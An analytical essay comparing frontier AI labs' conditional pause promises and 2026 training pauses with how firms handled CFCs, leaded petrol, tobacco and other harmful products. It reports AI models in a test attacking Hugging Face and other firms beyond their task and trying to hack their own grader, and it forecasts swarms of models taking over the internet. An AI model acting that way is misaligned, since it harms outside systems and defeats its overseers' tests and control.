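Cigarettes mainly harm smokers, who therefore had a reason to give them up, as patients would have had with thalidomide. Many did quit, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to roughly one in ten now. But the decline was slow because nicotine is addictive, the diseases take decades to develop, and the companies' campaign gave smokers a reason to put off quitting. This allowed manufacturers to stay very profitable by raising prices.

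### Five differences from CFCs

| | CFCs (DuPont, 1988) | Leaded petrol (Ethyl, 1926) | Cigarettes (from 1954) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the firm sell a substitute? | Yes, though some still needed testing | Others could sell alternatives; Ethyl had only lead ready | No safe one |
| Share of income at stake | About 2% of sales | Nearly all of Ethyl's, less of its owners' | Nearly all |
| Who controlled the research? | Mostly governments and universities | Mostly the industry, until the 1960s | Outsiders found the harm; the industry funded rival work |
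| How visible was the harm? | Instruments had measured ozone loss | Workers' deaths were obvious, harm to the public was not | Clear in statistics, slow to appear in any one smoker |
| Could an outside body compel a stop? | Yes, through US law and a treaty | Some states and cities could; no federal agency could | Only by new laws |

CFCs differ from leaded petrol and cigarettes on most of these points, so the table cannot show which point mattered most. It does show that good independent evidence is not enough to make a company stop selling a product. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, the case against cigarettes was at least as strong as the case against CFCs in 1988. A substitute is not enough either. Motorists could buy unleaded petrol with good anti-knock properties from Sun Oil, and according to Moore it cost less, but that gave Ethyl no reason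 to stop.

Between 1926 and 1973, independent scientists began to study lead, carmakers came to need unleaded petrol, and a federal agency gained the power to act. Independent scientists also began to study cigarettes in this period, but the other two changes had no equivalent for cigarettes, and sales continued. At least one of those two changes was probably decisive for leaded petrol, but they came too close together to separate their effects.

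Regulators had little power over cigarettes for a long time. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning that smoking "may be hazardous". The FDA gained authority over cigarettes in 2009, under a law that forbids it to ban them outright.

The government also tried to find a substitute. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* says the National Cancer Institute gave manufacturers seats on the committee planning a less hazardous cigarette, partly because they would have to make it. No safe cigarette resulted. Philip Morris International, which sells outside the United States, now offers heated tobacco and says it wants to replace cigarettes entirely. This fits the view that substitutes matter, but the company still sells hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year.

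### What California's advisers took from tobacco and oil

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the tobacco and oil industries to argue that governments should require transparency and have outsiders check companies' safety claims. The oil case resembles the tobacco one. In 1968 researchers commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

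These cases support the argument for outside checks, since the companies concealed or contradicted what they knew. They are weaker evidence that disclosure would make a company stop, because the tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes after their secrets came out. The report calls transparency necessary but insufficient.

The paper also says its comparison is not meant to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies, or that AI will develop in the same way. It points out that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks with thresholds that are supposed to trigger specific action. It adds that it is too early to know whether the companies will live up to these declarations.

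## Promises to stop made by frontier AI companies

The safety frameworks that California's advisers thought too new to judge are conditional promises, like DuPont's promise in a 1975 advertisement to give up CFCs if it saw "reputable evidence" of harm. But they are far more detailed. Most describe a threshold and name the people who decide whether a model has crossed it. The largest companies have also added a clause about what happens if competitors don't stop, which DuPont left out.

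### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to publish a framework for staying below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

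This promise covers building a model as well as selling it, and it applies even if a company's rivals continue building theirs. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models. A company could technically keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. Nobody can fine a company that breaks the promise.

### Triggers, judges and rivals

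OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. An internal group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It would have to say so publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival.

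Google DeepMind's wording has become looser. In May 2024 it wrote that if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or add further protocols. In February 2025 it wrote instead that its response may include a hold, and added that its use of the safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, ties its duty to delay even more closely to what competitors do.

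| | What triggers a halt | Who judges | What must stop | If rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk above the company's own threshold, with no adequate safeguard | The company | Development or deployment | No exception |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A Critical capability without adequate safeguards | The chief executive, with board oversight | Development | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within limits |
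| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | Internal review bodies | Deployment; development only "may" stop | Its safeguards may depend on theirs |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A model that crosses the AI research threshold, if rivals are far behind or all of them are careful | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Development and deployment, for as long as needed | No duty to delay |

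### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's promise was once the firmest of these. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its commitments substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

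Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place, but by then a footnote let Anthropic lower the safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. This version also narrowed a security standard, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days after the change took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing resembles the FAA's practice of issuing an easier specification each time Boeing missed one.

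The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic therefore gave up the commitment as it was becoming likely to matter.

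Anthropic's reason was the problem that CFC producers faced before the Montreal Protocol. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

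The critics are right that the change was large, though the older footnote had already made the promise less firm than it sounded. Before 2026, Anthropic had to hold back unless a rival was being reckless. Now it has to hold back in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can make such an argument, it must match their precautions.

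Neither duty applies if one close rival is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. The more rivals there are, the less likely Anthropic is to have evidence about all of them. Suppose every rival is careful, and Anthropic has an independent 70% chance (an invented figure) of getting strong evidence of this for each one. It would then have evidence about all of them 49% of the time with two rivals, and only 17% of the time with five. AI companies keep their models and safeguards largely secret, so the real chance may well be lower. When the evidence is missing, Anthropic is free to continue, as Ethyl was with leaded petrol in 1926.

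The policy still leaves Anthropic free to pause, as it would be without a policy, and Anthropic says in it that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The policy also makes some decisions harder to make quietly. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the risk report. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions.

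### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Both of Anthropic's duties to delay depend on a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

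Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If AI normally becomes nine times better in a year, by some combined measure of computing power and efficiency, then at double the pace it would become 81 times better (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows what happened next through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, an independent evaluator that read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example above, that would mean getting about 76 times better in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of two, and no measurement of AI progress could reliably detect the difference.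 METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 2 November Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to cross the threshold by itself, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

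Accepting a forecast was more cautious than insisting on measured ozone loss, as DuPont did. The research behind faster progress is already months old by the time a benchmark shows it, so waiting for proof would mean deciding too late. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and had redacted forecasts from the evidence that METR could publish.

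No pause followed automatically. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour, improve its own search for weaknesses, and publish risk reports with outside review. It had started some of this work in the spring. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to resist most attacks by the best state hackers, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. The 2025 version required, at a minimum, protection against theft by states for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

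In theory, meeting the threshold could still oblige Anthropic to delay if it were also far ahead. It would have trouble showing that it was far ahead while OpenAI had unreleased models of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the first filing that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone.

### Models that companies have held back

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text, because people might misuse it. It released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up little except credit for openness.

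In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but users in trials liked it, so the company released it. Within days, OpenAI started replacing it with the previous version. OpenAI acted on safety grounds, but the withdrawal cost it very little because the previous version was a perfect substitute and customers kept paying the same subscription.

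Restricted releases cost more. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. These organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost by restricting access.

OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 is the closest thing to a test of a promise to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, development should halt at that level until the company has decided on adequate safeguards. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning,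 in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. It then resumed part of the work with closer monitoring, but kept its largest planned training run on hold.

The two-week pause might cost OpenAI roughly $150 million a quarter, or 2% of its revenue. This assumes that the pause delays all later growth by two weeks out of 13, and that revenue would otherwise keep growing as it did between the first and second quarters, when it rose by $1 billion to $6.7 billion. The real loss could be smaller, because OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, or larger if customers left for a competitor. The new monitoring will also keep using computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the amount used by the work it monitors.

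Liu reports that some online commenters suspected OpenAI of marketing and wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell a safety decision from an excuse, as with the solvent maker that closed a failing plant after a study. But the timing fits OpenAI's account, since the Hugging Face attack was public and embarrassing. A company inventing an excuse would also have little reason to report that its next model might be dangerous.

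OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, and the public was using Astra by October. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) connects the second pause with mounting reports of AI agents going out of control. According to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it was broader than the first, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by the newest models. OpenAI also decided to begin a new training run instead of restarting the one involved in the latest incident, a small cancellation that wasted whatever the old run had cost. ChatGPT and the service that sells models to other businesses continued as normal.

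These companies have accepted delays and some wasted work, but safety evidence has not led any of them to permanently give up a model that was earning significant money.

### Not releasing, not using and not building

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, some favoured keeping future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

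These options differ in what the company gives up and in which dangers remain.

| Choice | What the company gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model internally but do not release it | Sales of that model | It attacks outside systems, sabotages research, or thieves steal it |
| Train it but neither release nor use it | Sales, and its help with research | Accidents during training and testing; theft |
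| Do not train it | Everything it might have earned or discovered | Harm from existing models and from rivals |

Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because the models that broke into its systems were in an internal test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and mentioned delays to the pretraining of a recent model. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

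Not releasing a model can also be a much smaller sacrifice than it looks. An AI company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, whereas a drug company has no other use for a painkiller it withdraws. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that this use is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company could therefore withhold its best model from the public for years while using it to extend its lead. Of the three choices, only not training a model resembles what DuPont did with CFCs.

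### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender human control over the future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They want proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

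This is broader than a promise about one dangerous model, since it could rule out a whole kind of technology. But Altman and Brockman set no first limit and did not say who would judge. Their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because even a temporary limit could delay a model, but no company can violate the limit until somebody puts a number on it.

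OpenAI does have a yardstick in mind. A week earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) had reported a proposal by Jakub Pachocki to base limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(–1/N)

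Suppose a language model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that nobody may go below without showing adequate safeguards.

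A company that reached a limit on perplexity could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning. Pretraining lowers perplexity directly because it teaches a model to predict text, but reinforcement learning can make the model much better at tasks such as programming without improving its predictions.

That would be unfortunate, because reinforcement learning is one of the two problems that Mills's sources worry about most. It rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them. This is a reason not to base a limit on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had suggested it only as part of the basis.

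### What usually ends an AI project

Most abandoned AI projects do not involve frontier models, but they show which pressures tend to work. In the 91 public cases that Chappidi and Singh collected, ethical concerns were common but rarely the only factor. Protests, expert criticism or press investigations contributed to about half of the decisions, and legal or regulatory trouble to about 40%. In roughly a quarter, the system did not work well enough. The 91 cases make up less than 5% of the incidents in the database that Chappidi and Singh used, so even public controversy usually does not lead to abandonment.

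A survey of practitioners covers 17 systems, including five that organisations kept developing although the practitioner thought they should have stopped. Technical difficulties were a factor in 14 of the 17, ethical concerns in three and the law in one. Some teams dropped a system because buying one was cheaper or easier. The survey is small, but it is one of the few sources on projects that ended before the public heard of them.

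Cost can also matter more than people would assume from the public debate. After critics attacked Alpaca, a Stanford language model, for producing misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the expense of running it.

Many apparent abandonments do not last. Chappidi and Singh excluded cases in which the organisation only moved, paused or modified the system. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed the software's facial analysis and kept the rest. Several practitioners said they would probably return to their abandoned projects when they had more time or staff.

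Few of those practitioners had a formal procedure for deciding whether to build a system at all. The frontier companies have one, and OpenAI's pause in August suggests that it can lead to a halt. These companies are also less likely to stop because of lack of money or poor performance, since they can raise enormous sums and their unreleased models worry people because they are so capable.

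## Do the causes carry over to frontier AI?

People who hope that safety evidence will stop frontier AI companies often point to other industries. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies have stopped making or developing profitable technologies because of safety evidence.
2. They did so under conditions that we can identify.
3. Those conditions hold for frontier AI, or people can create them.
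4. So people could get frontier AI companies to stop too.

The conclusion is only that a stop is possible. Someone could accept it and still think that stopping would be a mistake.

### Are there enough precedents?

The first premise is true, since Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx is enough to establish it. The dispute is about how common such cases are. Morrison (2025), in an essay against the belief that AI is unstoppable, lists London's electric taxis of 1897, human cloning, thalidomide, asbestos, leaded petrol, Concorde and the Apollo moon rockets. Most of these don't count as giving up a profitable technology for safety. The taxis were slower than horse-drawn cabs and kept breaking down, the moon programme ran out of funding, and nobody was selling cloned people. Thalidomide is the only item that clearly qualifies. Morrison also expected AI to disappoint its investors as the taxis had, but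 Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, gives a better list of abandoned technologies. States started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. They also gave up radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications. The list is probably too short, because weapons that were never built are easily forgotten and some may never have been recorded.

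The point about counting is fair, but it doesn't help much with companies. Nearly all of Maas's cases of deliberate abandonment are decisions by states, which don't lose customers when they give up a weapon.

Lists of restraint can also make it look more common than it is, because they leave out the temptations that people gave in to. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers look for possible cases by brainstorming, searching the literature and asking other people, then choose promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint happens.

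Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, objects in *The Coming Wave* that AI, like electricity and printing, has many uses across the economy, and that such general-purpose technologies eventually spread whatever anyone decides. Japan eventually adopted firearms, but only after its rulers had restricted them for about 250 years, so the example is a better argument against permanent abandonment than against delay. Electricity and printing also spread through many small inventors and workshops, whereas a handful of companies with huge data centres train the most capable AI models. A government can find those companies, at least until training becomes cheap enough for many others.

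The bigger gap in the first premise is that none of these companies permanently gave up the product it depended on. Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive for petrol but resumed them the next year.

### Six conditions

The table compares frontier AI with three products that companies gave up and one that they kept selling.

| Condition | Vioxx, 2004 | CFCs, 1988 | PFAS at 3M, 2022 | Cigarettes, from 1954 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
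|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can trace the harm to the product | Yes, after a trial | Yes over Antarctica, partly elsewhere | Yes, for several diseases | Yes | Only for small incidents |
| A substitute exists | Yes | Yes, though some needed testing | For some uses | No safe one | Only existing models |
| The product is a small share of income | A ninth | About 2% | A few per cent | Nearly all | Nearly all at OpenAI and Anthropic |
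| Few companies make it | One | Few | Several | Few | Few, for now |
| Rivals have to stop too | No | Partly, by treaty | No | No | No |
| An outside body can compel a stop | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only with new laws | In Europe, for sales |

The three halts differ most clearly from cigarettes in whether a substitute was available and how much of the companies' income came from the product. Cigarettes also came from a few companies, so having few producers is not enough to make companies stop. Merck stopped selling its drug without any rule that bound its rivals, but its patients had their own reasons to avoid the drug.

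Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only four histories, so it can't show how much each condition matters. Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence. For example, the comparison between DuPont and its European rivals suggests that the threat of American regulation mattered. The second premise is therefore partly true, since we can name conditions that helped, but nobody can say which combination would be enough.

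AI Impacts would add social norms to the list. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would lose its standing among doctors, which could hurt it more than a fine. Norms can also restrain research without a law, as they did for research on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. But after the editor of a major climate journal broke that taboo, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. A taboo on advanced AI would have to start much later in the technology's development, when thousands of people have already built careers on it.

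### How frontier AI compares

The harm traceable to frontier models has been small so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The models went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Investigators could work out who had done what, whereas no doctor could tell whether Vioxx had caused a particular patient's heart attack. But the attack injured nobody and did minimal economic damage.

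Amodei's larger worry is that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such models could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, so as evidence it resembles the 1974 case against CFCs more than the 1988 case. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive also called for a slowdown that September. The makers of CFCs, by contrast, responded to their forecast by questioning the science. However, a company gives up very little by calling for everyone to slow down.

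An AI company's nearest equivalent to DuPont's substitutes is the model it already sells, but that model could serve as a substitute only if every company stopped training new ones. Customers could then keep using the present models. If only one company stopped, its models would soon fall behind and its customers would leave.

Google and Meta have large businesses besides AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have little else, and much of their value depends on models they have yet to build. Karpf points out that Anthropic, while preparing its stock market listing, was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. No law or treaty could easily change the two companies' dependence on AI models, which is probably the biggest difference between them and the companies that stopped.

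Frontier AI has few producers, which should make a halt easier to organise, but checking that companies comply would be harder than for most earlier technologies. AI Impacts notes that a half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. A thief can also copy a finished model, unlike a chemical plant.

Nothing obliges an AI company's rivals to slow down if it does. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's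 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The public has made stronger demands, with more than 50,000 people signing an open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence in 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons because it did not think the models were reliable enough. The military cancelled the contract and later signed one with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The customer still wanted the product and found another seller, as police forces did with facial recognition.

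That dispute also points to a condition missing from the table, which is how much governments want the technology. No government thought its security depended on spray cans, but one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause in AI is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". States have sometimes given up weapons they wanted. Sweden was able to build a nuclear bomb by the late 1950s but formally dropped its programme in 1968, partly because the public had turned against it. However, the United States and Russia, which led the nuclear race, kept their weapons, and a halt in AI would need those leading the AI race to agree.

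The United States and China have begun to talk, and in his November essay Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline may help after an accident, but neither government could use it to check whether the other is training a model.

Maas names three features that helped past restraint: the technology took a long time to build, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell on the way; a single institution controlled the work; and the public disliked it. He found these features weak or missing in AI as of 2022. The first has since weakened further, because companies now sell one model while they build the next. Public dislike, though, has probably grown. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, says that voters in the 2026 midterms sent a message that they are "unhappy about AI" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for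 AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Who could compel a stop

Governments can end a very profitable activity when enough voters want them to. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, although a 2010 law extending their lives had been expected to earn the operators about €73 billion in extra profits. This carries over to frontier AI only if some government has both the power and the wish to do something similar.

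The European Union has the most power so far. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine the companies that make them. The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, over models that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. At OpenAI's sales rate in the second quarter of 2026, that would be about $800 million. A fine that size could make a company more careful, but it is far too small to make one abandon its business.

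The Commission may not have authority over the hacks that prompted its inquiry. Lawyers dispute the reach of the AI Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The models attacked these firms during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can keep a model off the European market but cannot stop a company from training it in California.

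The United States could stop training, since the leading companies are American, but it has no law for doing so. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei asked for mandatory tests, which President Trump's executive order on AI did not require. By November, according to Stanton, he had proposed that companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model, submit to government or licensed testing, and give outside evaluators nearly the access of employees. He also proposed limits on how fast AI can improve itself and on the industry's overall rate of progress. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, or the training and internal use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

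Such a law would create two of the missing conditions: it would bind all the American rivals and give an outside body the power to halt training. It would not be a ban, and Amodei doesn't want one. But an agency that can halt one training run could halt others if the evidence worsened.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf, responding to the September essay, agrees that a commercial race is likely to end badly, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the person offering the plan runs the company that is winning. Amodei is closer to Karpf on this point than Karpf's title suggests. Stanton reports that by November Amodei was writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could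 endanger everyone.

It's reasonable to suspect self-interest, because a rule that slows everyone protects whoever is ahead. But a rule can still be good when its supporters benefit. DuPont expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty still helped protect the ozone layer. Who sets the limits and judges the evidence matters more. Independent panels did that for CFCs, after DuPont had done a poor job of judging whether the evidence required it to act on its own promise.

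Congress may take up the subject soon, since Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Parthasarathy is more hopeful than Cohen that some Republicans will cooperate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

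Companies could move faster by agreeing on limits among themselves, but Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A divided Congress might be able to pass an exemption, since it would be a small change.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's unfair business practices laws and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders. Because the suit seeks to prevent harm, it avoids the main weakness of liability in the PFAS cases, where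 the large settlements came decades after the pollution. But a court is unlikely to shut down an industry over a harm that has not happened yet. The suit also gives executives a reason to say less about the dangers, since it uses their warnings against them, much as 3M told its staff not to write down their thoughts about PFAS.

The third premise is therefore only half true now. People could create the legal conditions, and some of the companies are asking for part of them, but nobody has a plan for making frontier AI a small share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's income.

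### When waiting is worth its cost

Most of these proposals would slow AI down rather than end it, so their value depends on what people would do with the extra time. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology when nobody knows whether it is good or bad. The firm can never scale it back down. A larger scale increases society's gain if the technology is good and its loss if it is bad.

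The firm weighs gains and harms differently from society. It may take an outsized share of the gains or bear only part of the harm, so it is too eager to scale up.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when society should wait. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing harm H. Waiting a year reduces the value of everything that follows by 5%, but if the technology is dangerous, there is a chance *a* that people find this out during the year and don't build it.

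Value of building now = 80 – 0.2 × H

Value of waiting = 0.95 × [80 – 0.2 × (1 – a) × H]

| Harm if dangerous | Value of building now | Waiting is better if the chance of finding out is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76 | Never |
| 100 | 60 | 16% |
| 300 | 20 | 2% |

When the possible harm is small, waiting a year isn't worth it even if the year is certain to reveal the danger. When the harm is 300, a 2% chance of discovering the danger is enough to make waiting worthwhile. But if the firm bears only a quarter of that harm, it values building now at 65 and prefers to wait only if the chance is above 23%. If the actual chance is 10%, the firm will build even though society would be better off waiting.

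Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. A regulator caps the technology's scale and adjusts the cap over time as new evidence arrives. The firm is free to act below the cap but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it. They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, regardless of what the firm privately knows or how eager it is to scale up.

The proof's main idea is that any reason that persuades an overeager firm to hold back would also persuade society. If the firm stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to, so the regulator has no cause to push it forward. If the firm goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator planned. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the cap is also the only rule that has that guarantee and that a regulator would have no reason to replace halfway through.

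Anthropic has set itself a similar, small speed limit. Stanton reports that the company waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on its successors. The theory fits one firm better than an industry, though, because it leaves out competition between firms. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave monitoring and enforcement as open questions.

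They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since more powerful models had not done significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. Amodei agrees about 2023, but his reason is that the models of that time were too weak to learn from. He compares studying them to prevent deception or cyberattacks to studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers today's models very valuable for safety research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the example's terms, he thinks the chance of finding out has gone up.

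### No second chance

In most of the cases where companies gave up a product, damage that had already happened persuaded them to do so. If an AI system killed most people or permanently took control from them, its maker could not withdraw it afterwards. AI Impacts argues that someone worried about nuclear waste will think two power stations are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint that would count as a success for nuclear power would not be enough for AI.

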